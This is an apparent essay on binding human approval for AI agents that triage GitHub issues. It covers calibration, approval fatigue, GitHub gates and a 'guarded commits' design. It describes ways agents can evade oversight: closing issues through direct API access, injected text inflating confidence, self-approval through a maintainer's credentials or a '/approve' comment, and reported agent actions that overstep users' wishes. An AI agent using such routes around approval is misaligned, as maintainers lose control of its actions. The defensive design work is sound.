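ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

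The two best models scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly recent model, scored worst, at 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated. This is a problem for triage because maintainers often pick a small model to save money, as GitHub did for its labelling run. The questions included arithmetic and the exact wording of books, so the scores may not carry over to software issues.

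*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, but the models were overconfident on some tasks and didn't lower their confidence enough as questions got harder. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers were right or wrong. The models that Johnston and colleagues used for labelling are about this size, so they might label issues quite well and still rate nearly every label "high".

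Gupta and colleagues had their models rate each answer high, medium or low, the same scale that GitHub uses, but they don't report how often each rating was right. The maintainers would have to measure that themselves. With the invented numbers above, they could stop reviewing high-confidence closures once the error rate was below 2.1%. If the rate were 2.1%, the chance of seeing 143 correct closures in a row would be about 5%. So they would need to check roughly 143 closures without finding a mistake to be reasonably sure that the true rate was lower. A small project might need years to collect that many.

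The written reason for each change isn't a reliable guide either. Gupta and colleagues found that the model stated a conclusion first and then argued for it in 40.8% of the explanations for wrong answers, compared with 5.4% for right ones. The model also ignored contrary evidence more often when its answer was wrong. A reviewer can learn from the agent's reason for closing 412 that both reports mention daylight saving, but has to open 377 to find out that it was about all-day events.

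### How carefully people approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default. An earlier Anthropic account gave 93%. Careful reviewers would also approve most requests if most were fine, so these figures are weak evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests, though they are often cited as such. If 5% of requested actions were mistakes, a reviewer who caught 80% of the mistakes and never rejected a correct action would approve 96% of requests, and one who caught only 30% would approve 98.5%.

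To measure c, somebody has to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

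With the invented figures for closures, a c of 0.136 would save 0.4 minutes per review, well below the one minute each review takes. The real c for maintainers could be much higher, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and the prompts showed commands, which are harder to judge than two bug reports. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. Still, the decline over a session should concern anyone who plans to approve 60 closures in one evening.

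People seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely a matter of taste, so they don't show that reviewers catch more mistakes, but people are at least reading the plans. This favours sending the calendar maintainers a few questions, such as "Do these two reports describe the same fault?", over a long list of changes with an "accept all" button.

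Many people turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Asking for approval too often can therefore lead people to switch the prompts off and lose the protection they provide. Even before that, the prompts can become the bottleneck that readers of the Commitizen agents' specifications feared.

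A second model could review the actions, since it doesn't tire and needs almost no human time. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of auto mode, such a check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

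Gupta and colleagues tried something similar for issues. After one model had decided that a report wasn't a bug, a different model looked for clear evidence that it was. They switched models because the same model tended to endorse its own earlier answer. For five of the six original models, the second check corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, but the net gain was usually only two to four issues out of 428.

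### Reviews of agents' pull requests

Pull requests are a useful comparison because a person customarily decides whether to merge them. Whether anyone reviews the code first varies widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of those that changed tests had no review, compared with 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of those that fixed bugs. Among people's pull requests, the share was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change.

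Reviewers seem to sort agents' work by its consequences, without a formal rule. Tests don't run in the finished product, so a mistake in them seems less urgent, though a bad test may let a faulty change through later. The share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviews has been falling, which may mean that projects are adjusting to the new volume.

Other counts differ widely. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that 7,408 of 33,596 pull requests by agents, or 22%, received feedback from a reviewer. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that only 1,249 of 11,048, or 11%, had no human comments, but it included only popular repositories and pull requests that somebody had already merged or rejected. A maintainer may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so neither count measures attention exactly.

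Time doesn't measure attention well either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's overall, although those from four of the five agents in the study attract more comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also finds slightly more discussion of agents' pull requests, but a longer median time to merge. A quick merge might mean a simple change or a careless reviewer. *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that the time between opening a pull request and its first approval can include time its author spent still working on it.

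None of these studies planted faults in pull requests to see who would notice, so they don't provide a value for c. The calendar maintainers could run a small version of Anthropic's experiment. Once a month, one of them could add a wrong closure to the queue and see whether the others approve it. They would need to use a staged preview or an old issue so that approving it did no harm.

### A delay in which people can object

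A closure can also go ahead after a fixed wait unless somebody objects. Anthropic uses this method for duplicates in its public Claude Code repository. A model searches for earlier reports of the same problem and passes up to three candidates to a script. The script checks that those issues exist, then posts links to them with a notice that the new issue will close in three days unless the reporter comments or gives the notice a thumbs-down.

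Anthropic's script reads the issue number from the event that started the run. In an earlier version, the agent supplied the number, so it could have posted the notice on a different issue.

The rule for gates also works for delays. Let q be the chance that somebody notices a wrong closure and objects in time, and d the cost of waiting. The delay pays when

p × q × L > d.

With the invented values for closures and a q of 0.5, a delay saves 1.5 minutes per closure, minus any loss from waiting. The careful reviewer saves 2.4 minutes but spends one minute reviewing, for a net saving of 1.4 minutes. The two savings are about equal, but the delay takes a maintainer's time only when somebody objects. We also lose little by waiting, because a real duplicate does no harm if it stays open for three more days.

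A reporter often knows things that a reviewer would have to look up. The reporter of issue 412 has seen weekly meetings move by an hour and can quickly tell that a report about all-day events is different. But silence doesn't prove agreement, because the reporter may be on holiday, have missed the notification or have given up on the project. Reporters are less likely to answer about older issues, so q is probably lowest in the old backlogs where automatic closing is most tempting.

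An objection also has to stop the planned action. Anthropic had to repair a related program that closed inactive issues even after people had replied to its warning. The program now leaves an issue open if a person has commented since the warning or if the issue has at least ten upvotes. The calendar maintainers should test this part of their workflow first, because inviting objections and then ignoring them is worse than giving no notice.

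azkore (2026), in *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale*, counted 10,069 closed issues with the duplicate label in the repository by the middle of March. It is a weak source, since a GitHub user had Claude gather the data and write the analysis, and the count doesn't show how many of the closures were wrong. But the analysis does identify a plausible flaw. Another automated job locks closed issues after seven days, so a reporter who returns later can't comment and has to file a new report. The duplicate bot may then match the new report to the locked one and close it too, even though nobody has fixed the fault. A check that refuses to treat an issue as a duplicate of a closed, unfixed one would break the cycle.

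Next.js lets people object after an issue is closed instead of before. When a maintainer closes an issue, a comment explains how to request a reopening within 14 days. If the reporter or someone who had commented earlier makes the request, the issue reopens automatically. This keeps the list of open issues short, but people have to act to bring an issue back, whereas in Anthropic's version an objection prevents the closure.

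After the first month, the Next.js maintainers let agents decide to close the clearest issues without a person. An issue needs a score of at least 80, and a second agent then looks for reasons to keep it open. If both agents favour closing, a separate program closes the issue. The maintainers began with a limit of 25 closures a week, and people can still have an issue reopened. The maintainers had a month of their own decisions to compare with the scores, which most projects don't have when they choose an automation level. Changes to the code still require a person's review.

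### The six actions in the calendar repository

Different actions call for different treatment, and most don't need a maintainer's approval beforehand. The calendar maintainers could reasonably start with this arrangement:

| Action | When it takes effect | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a label | Immediately, with a weekly list for the maintainers | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo |
| Post a comment | Immediately if it only links to related issues, otherwise after approval | A false answer can mislead the reporter, and deleting it later may not help |
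| Ask for missing information | Immediately, once per issue | An unnecessary question wastes a little of one person's time |
| Assign someone | When that person agrees | Only the assignee knows whether they have time |
| Close as duplicate | Three days after a link to the original, if nobody objects | The reporter is well placed to notice a mistake |
| Open a pull request | Immediately, as a draft | A maintainer decides at the merge |

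The person who would do the work approves the assignment, as in the Kubernetes group that asks people first, because a maintainer would be guessing whether that person has time. GitHub's feature doesn't cover comments, so the maintainers would have to build the gate for those into their own executor.

If the reporter of issue 412 objects, the closure should go to a maintainer, not back to the agent. The agent has already compared 412 with 377 and reached the wrong conclusion, and it might do so again even after reading the objection. Disputed closures are also the ones most worth a minute of a person's time, because an objection from someone who knows the fault raises the chance of a mistake well above 5%.

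## What makes a person's approval binding?

An approval is binding if the action can't happen without it and the action taken is the one the person approved. Suppose the reporter of issue 412 objects to closing it and the decision goes to a maintainer. The maintainer's refusal can keep the issue open only if the agent has no other way to close it.

GitHub describes the approvals in its issue feature as "a workflow convenience, not a security control". Depending on the repository's automation level, the feature can hold an agent's changes in a panel for approval, but it leaves the agent's ordinary access in place. An agent with permission to change issues can still close one immediately by sending a normal request through GitHub's programming interface. A program that uses this interface also controls whether its change is marked as a suggestion, which affects whether the change waits for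 approval.

GitHub advises controlling agents with permissions instead. Permissions are too coarse for the calendar repository, because the permission to close issues also covers labels and comments. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate job makes the changes, so the agent has no write credential and can't change issues directly. But the model still rates its own confidence, so injected text could raise that rating enough for issue 398 to be closed without review at the default automation level.

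### Gates that GitHub enforces

GitHub has stronger gates for releasing software and for changing code. One gate uses environments, which are named settings that a workflow job can refer to. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, maintainers can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers of an environment. A job that refers to the environment can't start or read the environment's secrets until one of the reviewers approves.

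The calendar maintainers could use environment approvals for issue closures, although GitHub designed this feature for deployments. They would put closing in a separate job and store that job's write token as an environment secret. The agent could still request a closure, but the closing job would not get the token until a maintainer approved the job. The job that adds labels would still have the same write permission, so the maintainers would be relying on its code to only add labels.

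Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so the maintainers could list a trusted contributor who can't change the code. An environment can also have a timer that delays a job by up to 30 days. Setting it to 4,320 minutes would create the three-day wait before closing a duplicate, but objections don't stop the timer, so the job would have to read the issue's latest comments when it started.

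A required reviewer approves a job, not a particular comment or closure, so the maintainer has to open the request that the agent stored to see what the job will do. The agent has exited by then, though, so it can't rewrite the request while the maintainer is reading it.

Branch protection can tie an approval to the specific code changes it covers. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require a number of approving reviews from people with write access before anyone merges into a protected branch. GitHub records the diff (the exact set of changes) when a reviewer approves it. If the maintainers have turned on dismissal of stale approvals and the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again.

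Unless new commits cancel earlier approvals, a developer can get harmless code approved and then push something different. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that this can happen through carelessness or as a deliberate attack. GitHub also offers a milder setting that keeps old approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals for those worried that someone will add unreviewed code to an approved pull request.

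Both gates have exceptions that maintainers need to check. By default, administrators can bypass required reviewers and branch protection, though a project can turn this off. Rulesets, a newer way to protect branches, can also exempt a role, a team or an app. An ordinary bypass leaves a prominent record, but an exemption silently skips the rules, according to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025). GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation that makes many changes. A maintainer might well exempt an issue agent for that reason, which would remove the gate where it is most needed.

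Required status checks, which are results such as "tests passed" that GitHub must receive before it allows a merge, have a similar weakness. Any person or app with write access can report one unless the maintainers specify which app it must come from. If a project recorded a maintainer's consent as a status check without that restriction, an agent with write access could report the consent itself.

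Maintainers can also let a program give an approval that was reserved for a person. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists approving a waiting workflow run among the operations available in GitHub Agentic Workflows. If a project permits this operation, an agent may approve runs that were waiting for a person.

### Guarded commits

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a design that checks the approval when the agent acts. They note that before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also carried it out, using their own login. With an agent, a person may review the change in one program while the agent holds the credential in another, so the merge can go ahead whether or not the review happened.

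A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify which text she read, which version of the rules applied, or which action she meant to approve. In a guarded commit, her decision becomes a detailed record that a program called the adapter must check before it acts. Only the adapter has the credential. It resembles GitHub's executor but also requires proof of approval.

An action goes through these steps:

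1. A transaction manager, which is separate from the agent, notes the current version of the approval policy and the latest entry in a ledger of past decisions. Both stay fixed, or "pinned", for this action.
2. A validator examines the plan, a chart of the possible steps, to make sure every path to the action passes through the right kind of approval.
3. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence and approves the action, edits it or rejects it.
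4. A ledger service stores the decision with the evidence, the reviewer's identity, the policy version and a hash of the approved content. It can add entries but not change old ones.
5. The adapter compares this record with the pending action and carries the action out only if four conditions hold.

The conditions are:

- **Path.** The steps actually taken crossed an approval gate of the type required for that path. If the calendar maintainers required a security specialist for reports of security flaws, an ordinary maintainer's approval wouldn't be enough to close issue 398. The record of the steps comes from the program that runs them, never from the model.
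- **Pinned versions.** The reviewer decided under the same policy version and the same state of the ledger that the manager noted at the start.
- **Content.** The content about to take effect has the same hash as the content the reviewer approved.
- **Reuse and automation.** If an earlier decision or an automatic rule stands in for a new review, it passes extra tests of its own.

The adapter can use a decision only once per transaction. Alternate precedence, the DECLARE template that requires a new approval for every closure, has a similar effect, but it constrains only the order of events, so it would accept an approval followed by a closure with a different comment.

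The guarantee fails if the agent can reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest keeping the credential in a sandbox the agent can't enter, blocking the agent's network access to the merge or publishing service, or issuing a short-lived token that works only for one action with specific content. GitHub's permissions can't restrict a token to one action with specific content, so the calendar maintainers would have to rely on keeping the token in the executor's job.

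The manager, the validator, the ledger service and the adapter must also be uncompromised, because an attacker who controls any of them can defeat the check. An attacker who controls only the agent can prevent approved actions but can't forge an approval.

### A closing comment changed after approval

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed guarded commits for actions that nobody can cleanly undo, such as merging or publishing. A maintainer can reopen an issue, but people may read and act on the closing comment before anyone deletes it.

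Suppose the agent proposes to close issue 405 as a duplicate of 310 with the comment "This is the fault described in 310. Please follow that issue for updates." A maintainer reads both reports and approves at 18:30. Before the adapter acts, a stranger replies with a link to an unofficial "fixed" version of the library. The agent reads the reply, adds the link to its closing comment and sends the adapter the new text. The hashes and version numbers below are invented.

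| Condition | When the maintainer approved | When the adapter checks | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path | The plan requires a maintainer's approval for duplicates | The run passed that gate | Yes |
| Pinned versions | Policy 7, ledger up to entry 212 | The same | Yes |
| Content | Hash 9c41 | Hash e07b | No |
| Reuse and automation | A new decision by a person | The same | Yes, with nothing to test |

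The content condition fails, so the adapter leaves 405 open and the changed comment needs a new review. The result is the same whether the agent added the link by mistake or because of an instruction in the stranger's reply. Had the adapter closed 405, a plain log would show an approval at 18:30 and a closure at 18:31, which would look correct.

The maintainer can still edit the comment before approving it. If they do, the ledger stores separate hashes of the agent's draft, the maintainer's edit and the resulting comment. Applying the edit to the draft must produce exactly that comment, and the adapter will post only it.

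The hash has to cover everything that matters about the action. If it covered only the comment, the agent could use the approved text to close issue 398. For a closure, the hash should include the repository, the issue number, the type of action, the original issue and the comment.

A hash doesn't help if the issue changes while the proposal stays the same. Suppose that a few seconds after the approval, the reporter of issue 405 writes that the older fault affected only imported birthdays. The closing comment still has hash 9c41, and none of the four conditions requires the adapter to read the issue again, so the adapter closes 405 despite the objection.

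LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes a system that corrects customer records at the online legal services company. The model can propose a change but has no tool for making one. An authorised employee approves the proposal in the Slack thread where it appeared. The company's software then reads the record again and rejects the change if the current values differ from the values the proposal was based on. LegalZoom doesn't report how often this check has stopped a change, but it takes very little work to add.

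The calendar executor could compare the issue's state and comments with those the maintainer saw. It should count only new comments from the reporter and the maintainers, so that strangers can't hold up closures.

A network failure after the adapter sends its request can also leave it unclear whether GitHub posted the approved comment. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the adapter tries again with a key derived from the approval record, so that the second attempt counts as the same request. This works only if the receiving service or the adapter recognises the repeated key. Otherwise the reporter could get the same comment twice.

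### Reused approvals and the evaluation

Checking every action this way doesn't reduce the number of reviews, so the design also lets a past decision cover a new case. The policy version must be the same, the two cases must match exactly after a program removes irrelevant differences such as line endings, and the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority. For a pull request, the match includes the repository, the changes, and the test and code analysis results. The ledger service then adds a new record that refers to the old decision, and the adapter checks the new record as usual.

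A project can also write rules that exempt a declared class of cases from review. Bindschaedler and colleagues exempted pull requests that changed only documentation. They also exempted translations of short passages on low-risk subjects if the translations passed automatic checks of terminology and structure.

In a test on 999 synthetic plans, the validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The faulty plans had a missing approval gate, a gate of the wrong type, or a gate that covered only some of the paths. The test shows that the validator handles the faults its designers put into the plans, but not whether a real agent could get around the gate, because it involved neither an agent nor a credential.

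The researchers replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from public data to find out how many reviews the system might save. The decisions were about agents' pull requests on GitHub, machine translations that people had corrected for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. A "disagreement" is a case in which the system's decision differed from the person's.

| | Pull requests | Translations | Writing suggestions |
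| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided by reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided by reuse and a rule | 8.5% | 25.0% | No rule tested |
| Disagreement, all cases | 0.1% | 10.6% | No rule tested |
| Disagreement, avoided reviews only | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% (reuse only) |

The figures for all cases understate disagreement because they include the cases that a person would still review, where no disagreement is possible. For translations, the overall rate was 10.6%, but the person had decided differently in about 42% of the reviews the system skipped. Among the skipped reviews that the rule added, the rate was about 63%. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the rule unsafe and don't recommend using it. The ledger records which rule made each decision, so they could trace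 the extra disagreements to this rule.

The result is more encouraging for pull requests, where the recorded decision differed in about 1% of the roughly 2,800 reviews that reuse and the documentation rule would have skipped. Nearly all the saving came from the rule, because pull requests are seldom identical. Bug reports vary at least as much, so the calendar maintainers could expect little from reuse unless someone posts the same spam repeatedly.

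A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since a translator may have rephrased a sentence that was already correct. Agreement can also hide a mistake, as when a maintainer carelessly merged a faulty pull request that the system would have approved too. The rates also count a changed word the same as a false statement on a public page.

The replay can't show how the design would work in a live project either. Nobody deployed it or compared it with GitHub's existing gates. None of the public records contained proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures show how often similar cases recurred, not how many approvals a real system could safely have reused. The researchers tested the authority check with made-up credentials, and it blocked all the invalid ones. They also rebuilt the stored content in 252,386 cases, and the hashes matched every time. That supports the claim that a ledger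 can preserve what a reviewer approved, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read it.

The researchers acknowledge that their design adds little to a project that already has equivalent checks. For the calendar repository, most of the benefit would come from a required reviewer, a hash of the whole request and a second look at the issue before closing it. The policy versions and the validator are more useful in a project with many kinds of approval.

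### Who counts as an approver

The adapter can check which account approved an action, so the project has to decide whose approval to accept. SLSA's *Source*, part of a set of security standards for producing software, allows an untrusted person to propose and review changes but not to approve them. The calendar maintainers could treat reporters the same way. The reporter of issue 405 can stop a closure by objecting but can't authorise one, because otherwise a stranger could open an issue and approve whatever the agent proposed for it.

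At its highest level, SLSA requires two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch. They must agree to the final version, and their approval doesn't carry over to another branch or repository. The author can be one of the two, but an agent can't, because it isn't a person. GitHub deals with this by not letting whoever asked Copilot for the work approve it, and it extends the rule to whoever created an automation that started the work. In a project with three maintainers, this rule leaves two who can approve, and perhaps none during a holiday. LegalZoom has the same difficulty with small teams on call, so only a stricter version of its process requires a different person to approve.

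SLSA also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. One example is Dependabot, a program that updates a project's dependencies. The calendar maintainers shouldn't give an issue agent the same exemption. It might meet the definition, since a stranger can't edit its code, but a stranger can influence its decisions by writing an issue.

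A required approval on GitHub doesn't always come from a person. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop automated workflows from approving pull requests, but allowed these approvals by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the required approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. The announcement doesn't mention pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent, so a project that requires only one approval should check whether one Copilot program can approve the other's work.

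AI approval may be reasonable for documentation, where the replayed pull requests showed little disagreement. But maintainers who want a person's judgement should check both settings, because "one approval required" doesn't guarantee it.

The Hacker News reports that in 2026 Google removed three workflows from its Agent Development Kit repository. In those workflows, a trusted bot's identity could satisfy a check meant for people. Pillar Security, which found the problem, recommends giving each bot a separate identity with narrower permissions and using an approval signal that untrusted text can't produce.

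In the calendar repository, the agent that reads strangers' issues should therefore have its own account, and no other workflow should accept that account as an approver. A maintainer could approve the closing job on GitHub's website while logged in. A comment such as "/approve" shouldn't count as approval, because a model that writes comments can write that one too. The list of approvers should name the maintainers individually, because a rule that accepts any collaborator would also accept a bot with that role.

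Even a list of names fails if the agent can use a maintainer's login. Coding agents on a personal computer often run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out about Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. If one of the calendar maintainers ran the triage agent that way, the agent might be able to approve its own closures, and GitHub would record the approvals under the maintainer's name.
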